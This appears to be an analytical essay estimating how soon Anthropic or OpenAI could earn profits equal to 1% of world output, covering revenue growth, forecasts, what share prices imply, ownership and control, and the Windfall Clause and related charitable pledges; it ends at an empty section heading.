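Google's revenue rose from about $400 million to $6 billion between 2002 and 2005, according to Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026). That is about 25% a quarter. Anthropic started from a larger base and grew by an average of 87% a quarter over the year to September 2026.

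Larger companies have grown much more slowly. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI found only seven American companies in the past fifty years that went from $10 billion to $100 billion in yearly sales within ten years. Google took ten years, and the fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven, which means their sales grew by an average of a little under 9% a quarter.

Willison (2026) recorded from Anthropic's announcements that its revenue run-rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Ten months later it was nine times as high. A run-rate projects a year's sales from a shorter period, and it can fall. Even so, Anthropic is on course to achieve in about a year and a half, at most, the growth that took Tesla and Meta seven years.

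Nvidia shows that fast growth is possible at still larger sizes. Its quarterly revenue roughly doubled in a year, or grew about 19% a quarter. This is only partly independent evidence, because Nvidia and the developers are growing in the same boom.

### The number of quarters to a windfall

With a profit margin of 30%, a firm would need revenue of about $4.3 trillion a year to earn 1% of present world output. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came to $67.8 billion at a yearly rate, so its sales would have to grow 63-fold. It would also have to raise its margin, which was far below 30% in that quarter. If growth is constant,

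number of quarters = ln(63) ÷ ln(1 + growth per quarter).

The last two columns let the threshold rise with world output, by about 4.5% a year in current dollars, as in the IMF's forecasts.

| Growth per quarter | Quarters, fixed threshold | Quarters, rising threshold | Year reached, rising threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 11 | 11 | 2029 |
| 25% | 19 | 20 | 2031 |
| 20% | 23 | 24 | 2032 |
| 15% | 30 | 32 | 2034 |
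| 10% | 43 | 49 | 2038 |
| 5% | 85 | 110 | 2054 |

Adding five percentage points to quarterly growth saves much more time at the bottom of the table than at the top. Raising growth from 10% to 15% saves about four years, while raising it from 42% to 47% saves about three months. The profit margin also matters less when sales are growing fast. If the threshold is fixed, halving the margin to 15% doubles the revenue needed, which adds about seven quarters at 10% growth and two at 47%.

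The assumption of constant growth is the weakest part of the calculation, since growth nearly always slows as a company gets larger. Suppose Anthropic's growth rate falls by a twentieth of itself each quarter, from 47% to 44.7% and then 42.4%. Reaching $4.3 trillion then takes about 15 quarters instead of 11. If the rate falls by a tenth of itself each quarter, to 42.3% and then 38.1%, revenue levels off at about $3.1 trillion a year, below the threshold. The two paths would be hard to tell apart for the first few quarters because their growth rates would differ by only a few percentage points.

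Cape Fear Advisors had the same difficulty forecasting even one year ahead. It projected the next year's revenue at $193 billion or more using every growth rate it measured from Anthropic's accounts, but at only about $82 billion when it extended the third quarter's slowdown. The lower figure now looks too pessimistic, because Anthropic would take in $81 billion even if its revenue stayed at October's level.

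A supplier could reach the threshold before any developer. Nvidia's profit has to grow only 4.9-fold, which would take about nine quarters if profit kept doubling every year, or about 14 if it grew 12% a quarter, the rate the company expects for its next quarter. But Nvidia's customers would have to keep increasing their spending on chips at that pace, which they can't do for long unless sales of AI grow too.

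### What slows sales growth

Anthropic's share prospectus describes the market as more than $40 trillion a year, a figure that Cape Fear Advisors traced to the wages of all the world's knowledge workers. Anthropic had earlier pitched investors a market of $30 trillion, roughly the GDP of the United States. *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate* (Nolan, 2026) reports that analysts considered that number as much marketing as calculation.

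Wages are a poor measure of possible sales, because buyers will replace a person only if the AI costs less. If AI work sells for half what people were paid for it, the firm would have to replace work worth $8.5 trillion in wages, about a fifth of the total, to earn $4.3 trillion in revenue. If it sells for a tenth, the firm would have to replace more than $42 trillion of work, which is more than all the knowledge work in the world. At that price, a firm with a 30% margin could earn a windfall only if customers also bought a lot of work that nobody does today, or if AI spread to physical jobs.

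Price cuts have already slowed growth a little. If customers had bought the same amount at the old prices, they would have paid $600 million more, and Anthropic's third-quarter growth would have been 52% instead of 47%. The actual loss was probably smaller, since some customers use more when the price falls.

Much of Anthropic's growth has come from existing customers, who can't keep increasing their spending at the recent rate. Rijo reports that net revenue retention was about 900%, which normally means that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much. A customer that went from $1 million to $9 million would have to spend $81 million next year to match that growth. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that insiders attribute the stall in OpenAI's revenue to customers not increasing their spending.

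Finding new customers is easier than getting them to use AI heavily. More than half of the businesses in Ramp's data already pay for AI, but a tiny fraction of them provide most of the revenue. To use AI heavily, the rest would have to reorganise work, check the results and decide which tasks to hand over, which takes longer than buying a subscription. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products, including its programming tool Claude Code, is close to saturation. Anthropic's number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year, which suggests that demand was not close to saturation in September.

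Developers also need enough computing capacity to run the models. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged in late 2025 that the company's revenue could fall short of forecasts if it did not get enough. If a firm with $4.3 trillion of revenue kept 30% of it as profit and spent a third of it on other costs, it would have about $1.6 trillion a year left for compute. That is 40 times what Anthropic spent in the third quarter, at an annual rate, and seven times Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026.

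Anthropic's existing compute commitments come to only a little over $100 billion a year until the end of 2030. It could order more, but new data centres need power stations and grid connections, which take years to build. This makes 47% growth for 11 quarters in a row very unlikely, even if customers wanted that much AI. Better software could let a developer earn more from each chip, but the gain would have to be enormous to sustain such growth.

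### What could speed it up

AI that does whole jobs could bring in much more money from the same customers than AI that assists workers. A company with 100 employees who each earn $100,000 a year would spend $240,000 a year to give all of them an AI assistant at $200 a month. If it instead used AI to do the entire jobs of ten employees, and paid half of each salary for it, it would spend $500,000 a year, and the AI might later take over work from the other 90. However, competition could force that price down.

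Such an AI would also depend less on people's time, because an agent can keep working overnight, while an assistant needs someone to give it a task and read the answer. But EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's agents use more computing resources than its other products, so a rapid switch to agents would worsen the shortage of computing capacity.

Growth could also recover suddenly after a new release, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old. If automated research produced better models sooner, these recoveries could come more often. But a rival's release can take sales away just as quickly, so faster research would not necessarily raise any one developer's growth.

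### How earlier forecasts turned out

OpenAI has repeatedly brought forward the date by which it expects to reach $100 billion in yearly revenue. In 2024 it expected to reach that level by 2029, according to Fortune. A year later it was aiming for 2028, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* found no company that had grown that quickly from about $10 billion. An unverified projection in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) now has it passing $100 billion in 2027.

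Sceptics of these forecasts have done badly so far. Battelle (2025), in *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!*, called OpenAI's forecast for 2029 a "fantasy" because revenue would have to double every year from less than $4 billion in 2024. At that rate, revenue would reach about $16 billion in 2026, but OpenAI took in more than that in the second and third quarters alone.

Anthropic beat its short-term forecast. It told investors that its run-rate would pass $50 billion by the end of July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*, and it reached $65 billion. OpenAI is doing much worse against its most recent short-term forecast. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, reported in October that the company expected a $70 billion run-rate by the end of the year.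 Its run-rate would have to grow by 40% in December to reach that.

Extending past growth has produced estimates that were too low for Anthropic and too high for OpenAI. Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold since each passed $1 billion, and called it aggressive to assume that this would continue. If those rates had continued from the end of 2025, Anthropic's run-rate would have been about $61 billion by the end of October 2026, and OpenAI's about the same by the end of November. Anthropic's actually reached $81 billion and OpenAI's $50 billion.

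The record probably makes long-range forecasts look better than they are, because it covers the two developers that grew the most and leaves out start-ups that missed their targets and closed. Most of the forecasts for 2028 and later also remain untested, since a developer that is ahead of schedule in 2026 could still miss the final figure.

### Forecasts for 2028 to 2030

Stanciuc (2026), in *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*, reports that Anthropic's internal forecasts put its 2028 revenue at $190 billion to $200 billion. Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic's revenue to reach $685 billion in 2030, including $586 billion from businesses. Goldman's forecasts for earlier years are $52 billion in 2026, $136 billion in 2027 and $442 billion in 2029, according to *高盛预计Anthropic 2030年营收超6000亿美元，五年增长逾130倍* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. OpenAI's latest known revenue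 forecast for 2030, which Fortune (2026) reported in February, is more than $280 billion.

The last column gives the steady growth that would take each company from its third-quarter revenue to the forecast.

| Forecast | Revenue | Growth needed per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2027 | $105 billion | 32% |
| Anthropic's own, 2028 | $190–200 billion | 15% |
| Goldman for Anthropic, 2029 | $442 billion | 18% |
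| Goldman for Anthropic, 2030 | $685 billion | 16% |
| OpenAI, 2030 | over $280 billion | 13% |

OpenAI's 2027 projection is the hardest to believe because it requires very fast growth to resume almost immediately. The forecasts for Anthropic assume growth slows to about a third of its third-quarter rate, but this would still be nearly twice as fast as Tesla and Meta grew on their way to $100 billion.

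Goldman was one of the banks selling Anthropic's shares, so it had an interest in a high forecast. Its figure for 2026 nevertheless looks slightly low, since Anthropic would pass $52 billion if it kept its October pace to the end of the year. The research firm New Constructs was far more sceptical and valued the company at as little as $144 billion, about a tenth of the valuation at which Anthropic was marketing its shares.

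Even Goldman's forecast falls far short of a windfall. In it, Anthropic makes an operating loss of $40.4 billion in 2027 and an operating profit of about $65 billion in 2030, which is 5% of the present windfall threshold. The 2030 profit is only 9.5% of revenue. At that margin, Anthropic would need sales of about $13.5 trillion a year, more than a tenth of present world output, to earn a windfall.

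## Reading a forecast out of share prices, and seeing who owns the shares

Goldman Sachs forecast Anthropic's profits while helping to sell the company's shares, but the investors who bought those shares risked their own money. The share price is therefore separate evidence about future profits. It is hard to interpret because investors might pay the same price for a likely, moderate success as for a small chance of an enormous one.

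### How a share price sums up future profits

Investors pay less for a profit that is years away, because they could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime, and less again if the profit is uncertain. The discount rate, r, covers both the wait and the risk:

market value = next year's expected profit ÷ (1 + r) + the following year's ÷ (1 + r)² + the same for every later year.

At a discount rate of 10%, $100 expected in ten years is worth about $39 today. Expected profit is an average weighted by probability, so a one-in-ten chance of $1,000 counts as $100. Strictly, the formula should use the cash left for shareholders after the company has reinvested, which for a growing AI developer is much less than its profit.

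### Anthropic's listing and its many valuations

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold them at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Public buyers paid $93.5 billion, and seven technology companies bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately. The shares opened at $111.50 and ended the first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

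But Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, puts the company's value at the same closing price at $1.27 trillion. The two reports count different numbers of shares. Cape Fear Advisors found both counts in the final prospectus. About 13.2 billion shares existed after the sale. The fully diluted count is 18.1 billion, which also includes staff options, shares that staff have yet to earn, Amazon's convertible notes and a few smaller items.

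| 2026 | Share price | Value, existing shares | Value, fully diluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price, 18 November | $83 | $1.10 trillion | $1.51 trillion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $1.47 trillion | $2.02 trillion |
| First day's close | $97.17 | $1.28 trillion | $1.76 trillion |
| Second day's close | $88.91 | $1.18 trillion | $1.61 trillion |
| Low point, the following week | $73.85 | $0.98 trillion | $1.34 trillion |
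| Close on 30 November | $106.45 | $1.41 trillion | $1.93 trillion |
| 4 December | about $120 | $1.59 trillion | $2.18 trillion |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives the second day's close, and AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) gives the next two prices. By 4 December the shares were about 45% above the offer price, according to Forlini. The table leaves out 147 million extra shares that the banks bought on 20 November. Including them would raise the later values by about 1%.

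Mixing the two counts can make a rise look like a fall. *AI people are very, very, very, very rich* (Smith, 2026) gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion at the listing and $1.175 trillion the next day. The shares closed that second day 7% above the offer price, but the valuation seems to drop by more than a fifth because the first figure is fully diluted and the second isn't.

The fully diluted share count is better for reading a forecast out of the price, because people who receive shares later will also have a claim on future profits.

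### The chance of a windfall that a price implies

Suppose Anthropic might earn $1.2 trillion a year, and that investors would then value it at 20 times its earnings, or $24 trillion. If this is ten years away and the discount rate is 10%, that success is worth $24 trillion ÷ 1.1¹⁰, or about $9.3 trillion, today. If every other outcome were worth nothing, then

chance of success = present market value ÷ discounted value of success = 1.75 ÷ 9.3 = 19%.

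On these assumptions, the chance is at most 19%, because the other outcomes are worth something. If those outcomes were worth $1 trillion today on average, a 9% chance would justify the same price.

| Assumption | In the example | Changed to | Highest implied chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 10% | 8% or 15% | 16% or 29% |
| Years until success | 10 | 5 or 15 | 12% or 30% |
| Value as a multiple of earnings | 20 | 30 or 10 | 13% or 38% |
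| Yearly earnings | $1.2 trillion | $2.0 trillion | 11% |
| Anthropic's value now | $1.75 trillion | $1.34 trillion or $2.18 trillion | 14% or 24% |
| Present owners' stake at the end | 100% | 80% | 24% |

Changing several assumptions at once makes the range much wider. A discount rate of 8%, a multiple of 30 and $1 trillion for the other outcomes give a chance of 5%. A discount rate of 15%, a multiple of 10 and nothing for the other outcomes give a chance of 59%.

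The row for $2.0 trillion uses what the windfall threshold would be in ten years if world output grew by 4.5% a year. Earnings of $1.2 trillion would then be only 0.6% of world output. The threshold applies to profit before tax, but investors usually apply multiples to profit after tax. If tax took a fifth of the $2.0 trillion, the highest implied chance would be 14%.

The last row accounts for new shares. If a developer pays for compute or staff with new shares, its present owners get a smaller part of any windfall, so the chance of success must be higher to justify today's price.

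Choosing a discount rate is difficult because investors in young companies often use very high rates, such as 30%, to allow for the chance of failure. The calculation here already includes a probability of failure, so using such a rate would count that risk twice.

Anthropic's price doesn't require any chance of a windfall. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that a buyer at a $2 trillion valuation would earn 11% to 14% a year if Anthropic's revenue reached $193 billion next year and then grew as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade after passing $60 billion. Alphabet's revenue grew roughly fivefold in that decade, so Anthropic's would end up near $1 trillion. With a 30% margin, its profit would be less than a quarter of the present windfall threshold. If next year's revenue were only $82 billion, the same buyer would earn 2% to 4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% on a US Treasury bond.

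### Why fast growth could lower share prices

Share prices might underestimate a windfall because the growth that produced it would also raise interest rates, since people who expect to be much richer save less. In the standard formula,

real interest rate = ρ + γ × growth in consumption per person.

ρ measures impatience, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, the real interest rate is 3% when consumption grows by 2% a year and 11% when it grows by 10%. Adding those eight points to the discount rate in the example cuts the value of success from $9.3 trillion to $4.6 trillion. A market value of $1.75 trillion would then be consistent with a 38% chance of success instead of 19%.

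The effect on the whole stock market depends on γ, because the steady-growth formula divides next year's profit by r − g. If γ is 1, r and g rise by the same amount, and the market's value stays the same relative to its profits. If γ is 2 and ρ is still 1%, shares are worth 33 times profits at 2% growth but only 9 times at 10%. Share prices could therefore fall on news that growth was about to accelerate.

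The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that long-term interest rates are a better test of what investors expect from advanced AI. Rates should rise if investors expect very fast growth, and also if they expect AI to kill everyone, since saving would then be pointless. On this view, a Treasury yield of about 5% is evidence against explosive growth. If expected inflation is, say, 2.5%, the real rate is about 2.5%, close to what the formula gives for ordinary growth.

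However, government borrowing, central banks and ageing populations also affect interest rates. Workers who fear for their wages may save more, which would hold rates down even if the owners of AI were about to become much richer. Bond investors may also not have thought much about AI. Chow and colleagues reply that anyone sure of this can bet on higher rates, though such a bet could lose money for years before others agreed.

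An AI developer could still gain from fast growth, because its profits could rise faster than the discount rate. It could also earn a windfall without explosive growth, so low interest rates are compatible with a high price for Anthropic.

### Insurance, seizure and bubbles

Some people might buy AI shares as insurance. A paralegal who expects to lose a career if AI succeeds may want an investment that pays off in that case. Suppose an extra dollar would be worth three times as much to investors if AI succeeded as if it failed. A true 7% chance of success would then support the price that seemed to imply 19%.

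This effect is probably weak, because the workers with the most to lose usually have little to invest. The largest shareholders, by contrast, would already be very rich if AI succeeded. An extra dollar would be worth less to them then, so they would pay less for shares than the true odds justified.

The risk that a government would take much of a windfall also lowers the share price. If investors thought there was a 30% chance that the state would seize all of it, the highest chance of success in the example would rise from 19% to 27%. More generally, the share price reflects only what investors expect shareholders to keep, so a company could earn a windfall that its share price never reflected if they expected taxes or donations to take most of it.

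A bubble would have the opposite effect. Cameron reports that David Trainer, chief executive of New Constructs, called the listing an "unprecedented test of investor gullibility". Gerry Tsoukalas, an Oxford professor, pointed out that a first-day rise of 17% is about average for a new listing in the United States and reflects how banks price shares more than it reflects demand for AI. The analyst Gil Luria was more positive and expected the listing to encourage further investment in AI.

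The early prices deserve particular caution because the public bought only about 6% of the fully diluted shares, so a small group of buyers and sellers set the value of the rest. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after Anthropic reports its 2026 results, according to Fore's *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over* (2026). The price will be more informative once more owners are free to sell.

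The $26 billion private sale is even weaker evidence of Anthropic's value. The seven buyers, including Nvidia, Google and Broadcom, had agreed to pay whatever price the public offering set. Most of them also sell chips or computing power to Anthropic, so they gain from its spending even if the shares do badly.

Still, sceptics who think the price is too high need a better forecast of their own, and past sceptics badly underestimated AI revenue. The price is also a useful check on a windfall estimate. Someone who gives Anthropic a 60% chance of earning $2 trillion a year within ten years, for example, should be able to explain why other investors haven't already bid the shares up to the price that forecast implies.

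### Who would receive the money

Anthropic's founders and staff own a smaller part of the company than its outside investors do. The table uses the fully diluted share count and the first day's closing price.

| Owner | Share of the company | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, including notes it has yet to convert | 19% | $339 billion |
| Options and unearned shares of staff | 15% | $267 billion |
| Google | 10% | $172 billion |
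| Seven founders | 9% | $163 billion |
| Buyers in the public offering, without the banks' extra shares | 5% | $95 billion |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5% | $82 billion |
| The six other companies in the private sale (that purchase only) | 1% | $19 billion |
| Everyone else, including venture capital funds | 35% | $626 billion |

Amazon's stake in Anthropic is easy to underestimate because part of it is in notes that have not yet converted into shares. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, values the holdings of Amazon and Google together at about $316 billion at the offer price of $85 a share. That total excludes 1.5 billion shares that Amazon can still receive from its notes, worth another $132 billion. Amazon lent $6.2 billion on notes that convert at about $3.37 a share, so at the offer price its claim was worth roughly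 25 times what it lent. A 12% limit on Amazon's ownership delays part of the conversion.

Amazon has already reported some of this as profit. It recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). That gain reflects investors' expectations of Anthropic's future profits. Adding it to an estimate of AI profits would count the same money twice, once when investors expect it and again when Anthropic earns it.

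Fore puts the staff's holdings at $232 billion at the offer price, or about $44 million for each of the 5,300 employees. Individual holdings vary widely. Smith quotes Andrew Benson's estimates, which assume a valuation of $2 trillion. They are $200 million to $300 million each for people hired in 2024 and $10 million to $20 million each for those hired in 2026. Staff will receive over a third of their shares only as they earn them, mostly by staying at the company.

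Earlier investors have already collected much of the reward for betting on a windfall. Cameron reports that the venture firm Sound Ventures turned $435 million into about $7 billion, a 16-fold gain. Someone who bought at the first day's close would make about 14 times their money if Anthropic became worth $24 trillion, or less if the company issued new shares.

A charity has a much larger stake in OpenAI. When the company restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of it and Microsoft about 27%. OpenAI is aiming for a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it lists, according to Smith. At that valuation, 26% would be worth $325 billion, but the foundation's percentage has probably fallen because OpenAI has sold new shares.

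### Who controls the companies

Anthropic has separated the right to its profits from the right to run the company, which usually go together. Its seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits, according to Anthropic's registration statement. Ordinary shares carry the other 49.9%. Amazon, Google and the other corporate partners mainly hold shares with the same right to profits as ordinary shares but no general vote.

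The founders still can't choose most of the board. Zinner explains that shareholders elect three of the seven directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors.

| | Claim on profits | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of seven directors |
| Founders | 9% | Majority of the vote for the other three |
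| Amazon and Google | 29% | No general vote |

Anthropic's legal form also requires its directors to balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit, so the board could set lower prices or accept slower growth than its largest owners would like. Suppliers have some influence even without votes, because their contracts set when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

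OpenAI's foundation appoints the company's directors and also owns a large stake, so the body that controls OpenAI would receive a large part of any windfall. If Anthropic earned a windfall, its trust would receive nothing, although the company's own charitable fund would receive some of the money.

### What the fortunes mean for inequality

The financier Steven Rattner claims that Anthropic's founders and staff together are worth more than the bottom third of US households (Common Dreams, *Anthropic Team Now Worth More Than Bottom Third of All US Households*, 2026). The comparison partly reflects how little those households have, since many owe nearly as much as they own, and it would look almost as bad if Anthropic were worth half as much.

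Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Fore recounts his comparison with the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, whose fortune came to about 2% of US GDP, equivalent to roughly $600 billion now. Each of Anthropic's seven founders had about $23 billion at the first day's close, or one twenty-sixth of that $600 billion. If Anthropic became worth $24 trillion and issued no new shares, each founder would have about $316 billion before any donations, about half the equivalent of Rockefeller's fortune.

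Smith isn't bothered by great wealth and expects Anthropic to become more valuable, but worries about what would happen if only people in AI got rich. Whether that happens depends on where the profits come from, which share prices don't show. If Anthropic keeps a fifth of the gain from its AI, its customers get the other four fifths, so the founders get rich while other people gain much more in total. If the profits come mainly from replacing workers with AI priced slightly below their wages, the founders could get just as rich while other people lose a lot.

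### How much ordinary savers have at stake

Few ordinary savers could gain much by buying Anthropic's shares directly in the offering. The company set aside up to 20% of the offered shares for individual investors (Revell 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), which was at most about 1% of the company. Many more people own part of Anthropic through pension and index funds that hold Amazon and Google, but ownership of those shares is very unequal too.

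Suppose a worker has $100,000 in a fund with 2% of its money in Anthropic. If Anthropic's value rose from $1.75 trillion to $24 trillion, the worker's $2,000 stake would grow to about $27,000. For someone earning $50,000 a year, the gain would replace about six months' pay. An ordinary retirement fund is therefore poor insurance against permanently losing a job to AI.

A crash could cost the same worker more than the $2,000, because the fund would also hold chip makers and cloud companies that depend on AI spending. People with no investments could lose their jobs in the recession that followed. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy's Financing Web* (2026) points out that people who own no AI shares have no direct claim on a windfall but would still bear some of the losses if investors had expected too much.

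## Subtracting pledges, profit caps and taxes

A company's owners will keep only part of a windfall, because the company may have promised some of it to charity and governments will tax some of the rest.

### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is a contract in which a company promises, before it has any extreme profits, to give part of them away if they ever arrive. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate it with these rates:

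| Profit, as a share of world output | Rate on the profit within the band |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A firm earning 2% of world output owes nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% of the next 0.9%, and 20% of the remaining 1%:

0.01 × 0.9% + 0.20 × 1% = 0.209% of world output.

At 2026 values, the firm would give away $268 billion of its $2.56 trillion profit, or about a tenth. A firm exactly at the windfall threshold would owe only $11.5 billion, or 0.9% of its profit. Nvidia would owe between $1 billion and $2 billion a year at its current pace if it had signed the pledge.

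Each rate applies only to the profit within its band, as in most income taxes. If crossing the 1% line meant paying 20% of all profit, a firm with a profit of $1.27 trillion would keep about $1.26 trillion, while one with $1.29 trillion would keep only $1.03 trillion, so the second firm would be better off earning $20 billion less. With bands, a firm always keeps at least half of each extra dollar before tax.

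The 1% rate matches what a typical large American company already gives to charity, so it raises little extra money. Its purpose is to start the payments early. A firm that has paid small sums for years can't easily tell a court that it never meant to be bound by the contract, and whoever distributes the money can practise before the sums get large.

Directors of an American company must be able to defend a gift as good for the company. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day of signing. In their example, a firm has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060. Discounted at 10% a year, the promise has an expected cost of about $650 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

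This argument has weakened as AI companies have grown. If a developer had a 5% chance of earning 2% of world output in ten years, and investors valued the yearly payment at 20 times its size, signing would cost it about $100 billion today. O'Keefe and colleagues called the project time-sensitive because they expected the cost to rise as a windfall became more likely.

### Objections and replies

A signatory might try to book its profits in a subsidiary that hadn't signed, but the contract can cover the profits of the whole group. The signatory couldn't legally pay the money to shareholders first, because a company can pay dividends only from what is left after its debts. Selling the AI to an outside company wouldn't help either, because the sale price would count as profit and the owners would have no reason to accept less than the AI was worth.

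These replies from O'Keefe and colleagues are convincing, but they don't cover a company that spends its whole surplus on expansion and reports little profit while its share price rises sharply. Basing the payments on market value would cover such a company, though it might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

Competition is a harder problem, because investors choosing between two equally good developers would prefer the one that had promised nothing. The clause could therefore help the less public-spirited company to win. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the charity in shares and selling new investors a class of shares with a prior claim on profits. This would protect new investors, but existing owners would then bear most of the cost. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it can't avoid bad incentives.

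Enforcement is uncertain too, because a company that owed these sums would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. The contract could name courts with broad jurisdiction, make the company pay the other side's legal fees, and give the recipients a stake in the company. These terms would help if the company stalled in court, but not if it could bribe or intimidate the judges.

The proposal also leaves open who would spend the money. The options include elected decision-makers, a role for intergovernmental organisations and a right for individuals to sue over misuse. Some critics would prefer a tax, so that elected governments decide how to spend the money. But an American tax would mostly benefit Americans, who are about 4% of the world's people, while the clause could pay people anywhere. O'Keefe and colleagues don't want the clause to stop governments from taxing a windfall,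 and tentatively suggest that a fair global tax should replace the clause.

### When firms would sign

O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that companies have the legal power to sign a windfall clause, but that whether signing is in their economic interest is a separate question. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) study that question in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, using a model of a race to build transformative AI.

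In the model, each firm has a given capability and chooses how much safety to add. Safety slows the firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. Firms cut safety to win, especially when they are closely matched.

A clause that commits the winner to giving away part of the prize makes winning less valuable, so firms have less reason to sacrifice safety to win. In the main example, two firms each consider a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster. Without a clause, the model's equations give a 23% chance of disaster. If both firms pledge the entire prize, the chance falls to zero. Both are then better off if they value a dollar given to good causes at least about 60% as much as a dollar they keep.

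This condition is demanding for shareholders, and an investor who valued a donated dollar at ten cents would refuse the clause. The condition is easier to meet when the race is more dangerous. With five firms, the chance of disaster without a clause is 45%, and firms gain from signing if they value donations at about a third of money they keep.

Bova and colleagues also suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. Then no firm would have to compete against rivals that hadn't signed, but a single refusal would stop the scheme.

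Signing can still make sense once the firms know who is ahead. For example, a leader might otherwise accept a 50% risk of disaster and value a donated dollar at 60% of a dollar it keeps. Pledging 62.5% of the prize would then make full safety its best choice and raise its expected payoff from 50% to 75% of the prize's value. But a leader so far ahead that it could win with full safety anyway would only lose by signing, and such a leader is also the firm most likely to earn a windfall.

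The model assumes that there is a single winner and that nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster. A developer that expected huge profits from ordinary commercial success would need other reasons to make a pledge, such as goodwill among its staff and customers.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promised

In 2019 OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, created a for-profit arm and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the non-profit would get anything above that. In its October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares, and its non-profit foundation received about 26% of the company.

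The change helped the foundation in moderate outcomes and hurt it in extreme ones. Suppose investors' caps totaled $1 trillion. If the company was worth $1 trillion, the foundation would get nothing under the cap and $260 billion with a 26% stake. At $5 trillion, it would get $4 trillion under the cap but only $1.3 trillion with the stake. OpenAI also gave the foundation a right to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would restore part of the difference.

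Anthropic's pledges are in shares, so their value moves with the share price. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund that would hold 5% of the company and might make large donations or pay particular groups directly, such as workers who lose out to AI. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the fund received 846.8 million shares, worth about $102 billion at the 4 December price. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so it has set these shares aside without giving up control of them.

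The board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline. The baseline is reportedly the $83 offer price, which would put the next step at $124.50, about 4% above the price on 4 December. Anthropic has yet to publish the later steps. If the company reached $24 trillion, the fund could hold 17% of it if each step was 50% above the last, or 63% if each step was another half of the baseline. The board could also decide to add nothing.

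Anthropic also matches shares that its staff pledge to charity, three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. About half the staff take part. According to Canelakes, TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that Anthropic would add $53 billion, at $95 a share. Much of this may take years to reach working charities, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the donor-advised funds that hold some pledged shares have no annual payout requirement.

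The seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their own stakes, worth $112 billion at the offer price. When Fortune (2026) reported the pledge in January 2026, Forbes estimated each founder's wealth at only about $3.7 billion, so the same pledge is now worth several times more. In its filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

| Promise | What it covers | How firmly it binds |
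|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Up to 50% of profit in the top band | A contract with an outside body, if a company signs one |
| OpenAI's cap of 2019 | Returns above 100 times the first investors' money | Gone since the 2025 restructuring |
| Anthropic's fund | 5% of shares | Shares already transferred, but to an entity Anthropic owns |
| Additions to the fund | 2% of shares per step | At the board's discretion |
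| Anthropic's staff match | One or three shares for each share pledged | Written plan terms, with the cost already in its accounts |
| Founders' pledge | 80% of their stakes | Not legally binding |

Anthropic says its charitable commitments total roughly 20% of its shares, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). So more than half of that 20% comes from commitments outside the fund, and the founders could still withdraw their part.

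### Comparing taxes and public ownership

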